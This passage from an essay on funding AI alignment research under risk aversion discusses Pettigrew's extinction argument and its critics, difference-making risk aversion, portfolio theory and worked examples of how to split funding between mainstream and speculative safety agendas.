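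This first argument applies only to people who are risk-averse themselves. To extend it to everyone, Pettigrew imagines eight climbers who share a rope. The leader has to decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope and can't consult the others. Five would take the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back and concludes that people who make risky choices for others should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too. So even a donor who is indifferent to risk might have to choose as a risk-averse person would.

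Pettigrew doesn't endorse extinction. He says he doesn't know what to conclude, and hopes the paper will make people think harder about risk without changing where they donate. Many readers will see his argument as a reason to reject one of its premises, such as the claim that only total happiness and suffering matter. Pettigrew accepts that preventing extinction could be better if the existence of people, or their art and science, had enough value of its own. The ranking stays the same under large changes in the probability of extinction, but is less stable if the donations also improve futures in which people survive. With an exponent of 1.5, preventing extinction then quickly becomes the better choice.

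### Replies to Pettigrew

Two replies question the step from one person's risk aversion to everyone's. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that Pettigrew respects those attitudes in the wrong way. In his example, two people, A and B, both make the popular choices in Allais's lottery. Under the first option, A gets $1 million for certain and B gets a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Under the second, A gets a 10 percent chance of $5 million and an 89 percent chance of $1 million, while B gets an 11 percent chance of $1 million.

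Both people prefer the first option. But whichever ticket wins, the two options give out the same pair of prizes, sometimes to different people. Someone who looks at total welfare, as Pettigrew recommends, must therefore be indifferent between them, whatever risk function they use. Mogensen thinks someone who respected the two people's attitudes would choose the option they both want. This requires evaluating each option for each person, using that person's own attitude to risk, before combining the results.

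This can't be done for people who may never exist. Mogensen holds that a person has no welfare level in a future where they don't exist, so nobody can calculate how good a gamble that includes such futures is for that person. He tries valuing each possible population separately and then combining the values, but in one example this makes an option worse merely because it adds a person with a good life. Pettigrew has replied that people need to justify only their choice of risk function to others, and may then apply it to total welfare. Mogensen answers that this duty can't come from the aim of producing the best outcomes, which was supposed to be the basis of the argument.

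Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) make a related objection in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. What people do now will affect who exists later, and so what attitudes to risk those future people have. The paper gives the example of someone who can have a child in their twenties, with an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or wait and have a different child in their thirties, whose life would certainly be satisfactory. The first child would grow up to hate risk and the second to love it. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk favors having made the other choice, which suggests that the attitudes of possible future people can't guide the decision.

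Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also explain the climbing example differently. In their view, the leader should turn back because people shouldn't expose others to serious harm without their consent. This explanation doesn't require giving special weight to the risk-averse. They point out that a doctor may perform a risky operation on a patient who agrees to it, even without knowing the patient's attitude to risk.

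These objections don't help a funder who is risk-averse on their own account. The more important reply to that funder is that extinction is a poor way to avoid misery. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working directly against the causes of misery, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever the funder's attitude to risk, it is better to replace a given chance of a miserable future with the same chance of a good future than with the same chance of extinction. Attempts to bring about extinction would probably also involve war or other disasters that could make a miserable future more likely.

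They also find that risk-weighted evaluation can undervalue future options. In their example, every civilization has a 70 percent chance of becoming a utopia, worth 100, and a 30 percent chance of becoming a dystopia, worth −100. An empty planet is worth 0. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth −2, so a risk-averse person would rather end civilization on Earth than take it. If people wait before doing so, they have a 50 percent chance of developing the technology to prevent the same gamble on a second planet. Yet waiting is worth −15.5, while ending civilization on Earth immediately is worth −2. The chance of leaving the second planet empty reduces the weight on the best outcome more than the weight on the worst. This is a problem for using the rule to value alignment research, because much of that research is meant to give people more options later.

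### When preventing extinction stops being worthwhile

Alignment research that prevents extinction could still leave humanity with a miserable future. In the one Pettigrew describes, for example, a small oligarchy might enslave everyone else. A method that made AI obey whoever controlled it would prevent some catastrophes but could help such an oligarchy stay in power. A method that only partly worked might keep people alive in terrible conditions.

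A version with less extreme numbers shows how much of this a funder could accept. Suppose misery is worth −100, extinction 0 and flourishing 100, and their probabilities are 0.01, 0.29 and 0.70. Research prevents a small number of extinctions, but a share x of the rescued worlds are miserable and the rest flourish. The research raises expected value if x is below 50 percent.

With r(p) = p², turning extinction into flourishing has a weight of 2 × 0.70 = 1.40, and turning extinction into misery has a weight of 2 × 0.99 = 1.98. The research is worthwhile only if

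1.40(1 − x) > 1.98x,

which means that x must be below about 41 percent. Moderate risk aversion lowers the limit, but research that usually led to flourishing would still be clearly worthwhile.

The limit on x is much lower for a pessimist. If flourishing had a probability of only 0.30 and extinction 0.69, x would have to be below about 23 percent. The limit depends even more on how bad the miserable future is. If that future were worth −1,000 instead of −100, with the original probabilities, the limit would be 9 percent by expected value and 7 percent with r(p) = p². So funders who disagree about how bad the worst futures could be will usually disagree more than funders who differ only in their attitude to risk.

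The same numbers support Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's advice to work on misery directly. This table gives the value of moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another:

| Change | Gain in expected value | Gain in risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction to flourishing | 1 | 1.41 |
| Misery to extinction | 1 | 1.99 |
| Misery to flourishing | 2 | 3.40 |

Pettigrew's argument implies that a risk-averse funder would rather turn misery into extinction than extinction into flourishing, but turning misery into flourishing is better than either. However, there is only one percentage point of risk of misery to remove, so there is much less of this work to do than work on extinction, and it may be harder. A funder considering a speculative agenda should therefore ask who would control the resulting systems and what would happen if the method only partly worked. If two agendas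 were equally likely to prevent extinction, a funder should prefer the one that left fewer of the rescued worlds miserable, and a risk-averse funder should be willing to pay more for that difference than a risk-neutral one.

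## Risk to the world and risk to one funder's impact

A funder can agree that a speculative agenda would make the world safer and still reject it as too risky, because the money will probably achieve nothing. The funder is worried about risk to their own impact, but the case for insurance is about risk to the world, and the same grant can increase the first while reducing the second.

### What an altruist already holds

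Investors face a similar problem when they add a share to a portfolio. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, founded the theory that they should judge each security by its effect on the whole portfolio. In a passage quoted by McGraw Hill, he says that sixty railway securities are less well diversified than a portfolio of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly together.

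If B is what the investor already holds and X is the new asset, the variance of the total is

Var(B + X) = Var(B) + 2Cov(B, X) + Var(X).

Halving the purchase halves the covariance term but cuts the asset's own variance term to a quarter, so for a small purchase the covariance matters most. A volatile asset can make a portfolio safer if it rises when the rest falls. When every pair of holdings has the same positive covariance, adding more holdings lowers the portfolio's variance towards that covariance, but never to zero. Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*, calls this limit the law of the average covariance.

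For an altruist, the existing portfolio is the state of the whole world. Suppose again that mainstream methods have a 70 percent chance of success and that, if they fail, an independent agenda has a 5 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe. Success counts as 1 and catastrophe as 0. The table compares the agenda with a grant that improves every outcome by the same expected amount.

| | Chance of making a difference | Expected gain | Variance of the gain | Variance of the world's outcome |
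|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Sure improvement | 100% | 0.015 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Speculative agenda | 1.5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.204 |

The agenda has a 98.5 percent chance of changing nothing, but it is the only grant that reduces the risk to the world. Because it pays off only in catastrophes, its gain has a covariance of −0.0105 with the background outcome. The variance of the total outcome includes twice this covariance, which more than offsets the variance of the gain itself.

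### Wanting to make the difference oneself

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2024) call a dislike of risk in one's own impact *difference-making risk aversion*. They argue that it conflicts with pure benevolence, which they define as preferring one option to another exactly when the first is better. In one of their examples, Evie has $1,000 to give away. She thinks that work against human extinction has the highest expected value, but that her money has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of making the difference. If she gives to a global health charity instead because extinction work is too risky, she must mean the risk of achieving nothing. Aversion to risk in how the world goes might well favor the extinction work.

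Their main example, "Swap and sweeten", depends on a fair coin. The numbers show how good the world will be.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + x |

Option A adds 10 however the coin lands, while B adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails. Someone averse to risk in their own impact will choose A if x is small enough. But A leaves the world at 10 or 20, and B leaves it at 10 or 20 + x, with equal probability in each case. B *stochastically dominates* A, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Someone who cared only about how good the world is would have no reason to choose A.

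The mistake can lead to much worse outcomes. A person who takes the square root of their own impact, or applies the risk function r(p) = p² to it, prefers A whenever x is below 20. (The 2022 working paper gives 2.5 as the limit for the square-root case, which appears to be an error.) Either person would turn down an even chance of leaving the world at 39 for an even chance of leaving it at 20. Option B is also a hedge, because it has its impact when the world would otherwise be at 0.

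The same conflict can arise in alignment. Recall the move of researchers to a speculative agenda that lowered the mainstream chance of success from 0.70 to 0.69 but raised the overall chance to 0.7055, because the agenda prevented 5 percent of the remaining catastrophes. If catastrophe and success are the only outcomes, the move stochastically dominates staying put, so nobody whose concern is the world should oppose it. But the move also has a 0.95 percent chance of turning a success into a catastrophe, against a 1.5 percent chance of doing the reverse. A funder who applies r(p) = p² to the difference they make will value it at

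−1 + 0.9905² + 0.015² = −0.019,

and refuse.

### Two cautious donors

Aversion to risk in one's own impact causes more trouble when several people have it. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, two donors, Rio and Renzo, can each choose a safe project or a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing x lives. The risky project saves either nobody or four people, and if both donors choose it, exactly one of them will save four.

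If x is small, both donors choose the safe project and together do 4 − 2x lives' worth of good. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four people for certain. Under the square-root rule, each donor prefers the safe project when x is below 1. With x at 0.9, their caution reduces the total from 4 to 2.2.

Benevolent people can fail to coordinate for other reasons, such as wrong guesses about what others will do or different beliefs about the facts. Greaves and colleagues prove that if everyone maximizes expected utility with the same utility function and the same beliefs, at least one plan with the highest expected utility is stable, meaning nobody gains by departing from it alone. Rio and Renzo would choose badly even if they communicated perfectly and agreed on all the facts, because each cares about their own share of the result.

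Aversion to unknown probabilities has the same effect. Suppose an urn holds black and red balls in unknown proportions, and the chance of drawing black is somewhere between 40 and 60 percent. One donor can bet on black and another on red, and a winning bet saves 10 + x lives. A second urn holds equal numbers of each color, and a winning bet on it saves 10 lives. If both donors bet on the unknown urn, exactly one wins, so they save 10 + x lives for certain. But a donor who gives three-quarters of the weight to the worst case and the rest to the best case will refuse the unknown urn unless x is above about 1.1.

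Funders of opposed alignment agendas are in a similar position. If two agendas depend on opposite answers to a question, each funder may fear having backed the wrong one, although between them they are sure to have backed the right one. Funding many agendas helps even when their premises aren't opposed. If mainstream methods fail and 50 agendas each have an independent 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent. Real agendas share researchers, deadlines and ideas, so the true figure would be lower, but it is still a far better measure of the group's value than the 95 percent chance that any one funder will be disappointed.

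### Defenses of caring about one's own impact

A defender of caution about one's own impact could say that funders know more about the difference they make than about how good the world will be. A donor to a malaria charity can estimate how many lives a gift will save, but has no idea how much value the world will contain. Caution would then be a rule of thumb for doing good with limited knowledge. But a funder of alignment research who follows this rule ignores the most useful thing they know about a backup, which is that it pays off when mainstream methods have failed.

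Other defenses hold that making a difference is valuable in itself. Greaves and colleagues suspect that many people want to make a difference to give their own lives meaning. But people also object when somebody else spends millions on a cause with a 99 percent chance of helping nobody, even though the meaning of their own lives isn't at stake. It would arguably be a tragedy if humanity devoted all its resources to preventing an AI catastrophe that was never going to happen. Common moral judgments also give weight to actual results. Most people blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than an equally reckless one who gets home safely, and they may give more credit to a donor whose gift worked than to one whose gift only might have worked.

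These are reasons to want research to succeed, and perhaps to admire the people whose research does. They are weaker reasons for someone to prefer a small but certain success of their own over a better chance of avoiding catastrophe. The argument about wasted resources also applies to humanity as a whole, and a group that dislikes risk in what its members achieve together won't make Rio and Renzo's mistake.

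*Better difference-making views* (2024) is sympathetic to this kind of caution but finds the standard version unattractive. The standard version compares every option with doing nothing, which gives inaction a special status that people who judge acts by their consequences usually reject. It can also lead to paralysis. Suppose that either acting or not acting will cause a tornado through a long chain of accidents, but not both, and that each is equally likely to be the cause. The two options are equally good, but a person who fears making things worse will do nothing.

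The essay suggests several repairs. One is to discount large gains and large losses symmetrically, so that a loss counts as much as a gain of the same size. A funder who did this would accept the move that raised the chance of success to 0.7055, since the possible gain and loss are equally large and the gain is more likely. Another is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. After sorting, doing nothing in "Swap and sweeten" gives 0 and 10, option A gives 10 and 20, and option B gives 10 and 20 + x, so B is the best option. Sorting never favors a stochastically dominated option, but it no longer measures the difference a person would make in each state.

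The essay also considers comparing every option with every other, instead of always with inaction, which can favor long shots. Suppose the choice is between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. The sure option almost always turns out one life better than the long shot, but it has a tiny chance of being 999,999 lives worse, and a person who dislikes large shortfalls gives that chance a lot of weight. A dislike of risk in one's own impact can therefore be a reason for or against speculative research, depending on what the research is compared with.

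### Hedging against what everyone else funds

A funder who thinks about the world's risk should also look at how other people spend their money. Buchak points out that if everyone else gives to one charity, a risk-averse donor may do best to give everything to another.

In Buchak's example of the two charities, each $100 does 2 units of good if the charity is effective and 1 if it isn't. Suppose that exactly one of them is effective, and each is equally likely to be the effective one. Other donors have given $1,000 to charity A, and another donor has $200 to give. However that donor divides the money, the expected total from all the donations is 18 units.

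| Use of the $200 | Total good if A is effective | Total good if B is effective | Risk-weighted value, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 24 | 12 | 15.0 |
| Half to each | 23 | 13 | 15.5 |
| All to B | 22 | 14 | 16.0 |

By giving the whole gift to one charity, the donor makes the world's portfolio more diversified. A donor who ignored the other $1,000 would split the gift, and Buchak suggests that ignoring other money in this way may be part of why people divide even small donations among charities.

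Mainstream alignment methods resemble charity A in that most of the money already depends on them. But the table is based on the assumptions that B works exactly when A doesn't and that the good done is proportional to the money. A speculative agenda that failed in the same circumstances as mainstream methods would not be a hedge against their failure, even if few people funded it.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

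Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, shows that caution about one's own impact can lead to dominated choices even when a grant's payoff is independent of how well everything else goes.

A gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death does not stochastically dominate doing nothing, because it might make things worse. That can change once we count the value of everything else in the universe, which is very uncertain and independent of the gamble. For any target level of total value, the gamble helps if the rest of the universe falls short of the target by up to two lives and the gamble saves two. It hurts if the rest reaches the target with less than one life to spare and the gamble causes a death. The range in which it can help is twice as wide as the range in which it can hurt. If the probability is spread smoothly enough over both ranges, the gamble raises the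 chance of reaching every target, so it dominates doing nothing.

In Tarsney's calculations, a little uncertainty about the value of everything else can be enough for a gamble with positive expected value to dominate doing nothing. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that this background value lies between −500 and +500 lives, with tails that fall off exponentially. A gamble has a 50 percent chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two people. Its expected value is positive if the smaller chance is above 25 percent, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2 percent. For a gamble that might save 2,000 people, the thresholds are 0.025 percent and 0.3 percent, so long shots need more background uncertainty to bring the two thresholds close together. Tarsney thinks that real uncertainty is far greater, since nobody knows how large the universe is or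 how many beings it contains. On a rough estimate, an astronomically valuable long shot would then dominate saving one life for certain if its chance of success were well above one in a billion.

*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) proves more generally that whenever one gamble has a higher expected value than another, some independent background risk makes the first stochastically dominate the second.

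This strengthens the case for long shots with a high expected value and weakens the case for insurance premiums. In the earlier example, project L turned catastrophes worth 0 into mediocre futures worth 60, and project M turned mediocre futures into good ones worth 100. Each added 0.6 to the expected value, and risk-averse funders preferred L. If M instead adds 0.64, and the value of the rest of the universe is independent of humanity's future, with exponential tails and a 95 percent chance of lying within 3,000 units of its average, then M stochastically dominates L. Any funder who is risk-averse about the total value of the universe must then choose M, so L's insurance value can't make up for even a 7 percent difference in expected value.

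Tarsney's result requires the background to be independent of the payoff. Humanity's future can't be part of that background, because alignment research pays off only when that future is in danger. A funder who cares only about humanity's future therefore still has a reason to prefer L. Buchak similarly notes that the background is less spread out for someone who focuses on a particular cause or place. But such a funder has to explain why value elsewhere doesn't count. Some people will also find it absurd that ignorance about distant galaxies should determine what to fund on Earth.

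Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues against risk aversion on the grounds that, over a long enough series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a policy of always maximizing expected value. This argument is strongest when good and bad luck can average out. It has less force for a hundred grants to alignment backups than for a hundred unrelated medical charities, because the grants would all depend on whether mainstream methods fail, which happens once or not at all.

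### Whether to fund uncorrelated bets

A popular summary of portfolio theory is that altruists should fund uncorrelated bets. *Uncorrelated Bets*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a stock that has a 95 percent chance each year of multiplying an investor's money by ten and a 5 percent chance of losing it all. The expected return is very high, but an investor who kept everything in the stock would have a 0.6 percent chance of having any money left after a century. The post recommends spreading resources so that no single failure can ruin the movement.

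Commenters replied that this argument depends on compounding. An investor puts this year's gains at risk again next year, but a charity that saves a life doesn't stake that life on its next project. Others answered that skills, money and reputation do compound, so a movement can still be ruined. Both points apply to alignment. A research field that lost its credibility would be hard to rebuild, which is a reason not to stake everything on one agenda. But the need to protect the field doesn't make any particular unusual agenda more likely to work.

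By 2026, with much more money entering AI safety, the advice to funders had broadened from backing unusual projects to backing work that starts from a different worldview. Candidates include citizens' assemblies, campaign-finance reform and mindfulness training for safety researchers. These probably do have a low correlation with interpretability, but a good backup also needs a reasonable chance of working. If an agenda has only a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe when mainstream methods fail, its backup value is 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for one with a 5 percent chance. Citizens' assemblies might have a high backup value if they led governments to delay dangerous systems, but somebody has to make that case. The better argument for small grants to unfamiliar work is that they are a cheap way to find out whether it deserves more.

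The slogan also doesn't specify what the bets should be uncorrelated with. Suppose a funder can back two agendas, each with a 5 percent chance of working if mainstream methods fail. If they always succeed in the same cases, the second adds nothing and their joint backup value is 0.015. If they are independent when mainstream methods fail, it is 0.0293, and if they never both succeed, it is 0.030. Going from complete overlap to independence nearly doubles the value, but ruling out joint success adds less than 3 percent more, because two independent long shots rarely both succeed. It is usually more important to find agendas that work where mainstream methods fail than agendas that are negatively correlated with each other. A commenter from the giving organization Founders Pledge describes choosing climate projects this way, looking for approaches that would matter more if others failed.

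When the only outcomes are catastrophe and success, lower variance has no value of its own. The variance depends only on the chance of success, P, so two sets of grants that produce the same P also produce the same variance, however correlated the grants within each set are. Raising P from 0.3 to 0.335 increases the variance from 0.210 to 0.223, but it is still an improvement because success is more likely. Diversification is still useful for raising P, because it avoids paying twice for the same chance of success and because each line of research has diminishing returns.

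### Dividing 100 units of funding

Diminishing returns are often enough to justify a backup. Suppose a field has 100 units to spend, with x going to mainstream methods and y to a speculative agenda, and that the overall chance of success is

0.7(1 − e^(−x/20)) + 0.03(1 − e^(−y/10)).

The first term is the mainstream chance of success, which can't exceed 0.7. The second is the agenda's backup value, which can't exceed 0.03 and, for simplicity, doesn't depend on x. In both terms, each further unit of money adds less than the one before.

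| Spent on the agenda | Mainstream success | Backup value | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6953 | 0 | 0.6953 |
| 5 | 0.6939 | 0.0118 | 0.7057 |
| 17 | 0.6890 | 0.0245 | 0.7135 |
| 22 | 0.6858 | 0.0267 | 0.7125 |
| 50 | 0.6425 | 0.0298 | 0.6723 |

The best division is the one at which another unit would add the same amount on either side:

0.035e^(−x/20) = 0.003e^(−y/10).

With x = 100 − y, this gives y = 17. The agenda can contribute at most 0.03, but it gets about a sixth of the money because the last units of mainstream funding add almost nothing. If the field spent everything on mainstream methods, moving one unit to the agenda would do nearly 13 times as much good as keeping it in mainstream work.

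If a risk-averse funder counts the agenda's gains double, the best y rises to about 22. That is only five units more, whereas diminishing returns alone raised it from 0 to 17. Doubling would make sense only if the mainstream money improved futures that were already good and did not also prevent catastrophes.

These results are sensitive to how quickly returns diminish. If the 20 in the formula were 50, mainstream research would run out of good projects more slowly, and the best y would fall to about 4, or about 10 if the funder counted the agenda's gains double. Counting gains double matters more for weaker agendas. If the agenda could contribute at most 0.002 instead of 0.03, a funder who counted its gains normally would give it nothing, and one who counted them double would give it about 3.5 units.

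The calculation gives proportions for the whole field, and a small funder shouldn't copy them. If others have spent 95 units on mainstream methods and 5 on the agenda, the next unit does about six times as much good on the agenda as on mainstream methods. If they have spent 70 and 30, it does about seven times as much good on mainstream methods. The funder should give the whole unit to whichever does more good, even if that makes their own record look lopsided.

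### Hedging with investments

A funder who doesn't spend all the money now has to invest the rest, and might hedge there too. If alignment research becomes more urgent when AI advances quickly, the funder could buy shares in AI companies, which may be worth more in those futures. Here the covariance does add to expected impact, because a dollar buys more good in some futures than in others. If v is the good that a dollar does, scaled to average 1, and R is the return on the shares, then the average good per dollar invested depends on

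E[vR] = E[R] + Cov(v, R).

Suppose v varies by 13 percent around its average over a year, the shares vary by 25 percent, and the correlation between them is 0.2. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.13 × 0.25 = 0.0065, so the hedge is worth an extra 0.65 percentage points of return a year. Even with a correlation of 0.5 it would be worth only about 1.6 points. A funder who spread the money over many kinds of assets, and borrowed to bring the risk up to the same level, might well gain more than that in expected returns. Unless dollars become far more useful when AI advances quickly, ordinary investing is probably the better choice. (Someone who thinks the market undervalues AI companies has a different reason to buy their shares, which is to make a profit.)

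The shares' correlation of 0.2 is similar in size to the correlation of about −0.19 between the speculative agenda's gain and the background outcome, but the two are weak for different reasons. The agenda rarely works, but when it does, the gain comes only if other methods have failed. The shares will often do well when money isn't especially useful and badly when it is. They also pay in money, which helps only if there is still time to spend it on research.
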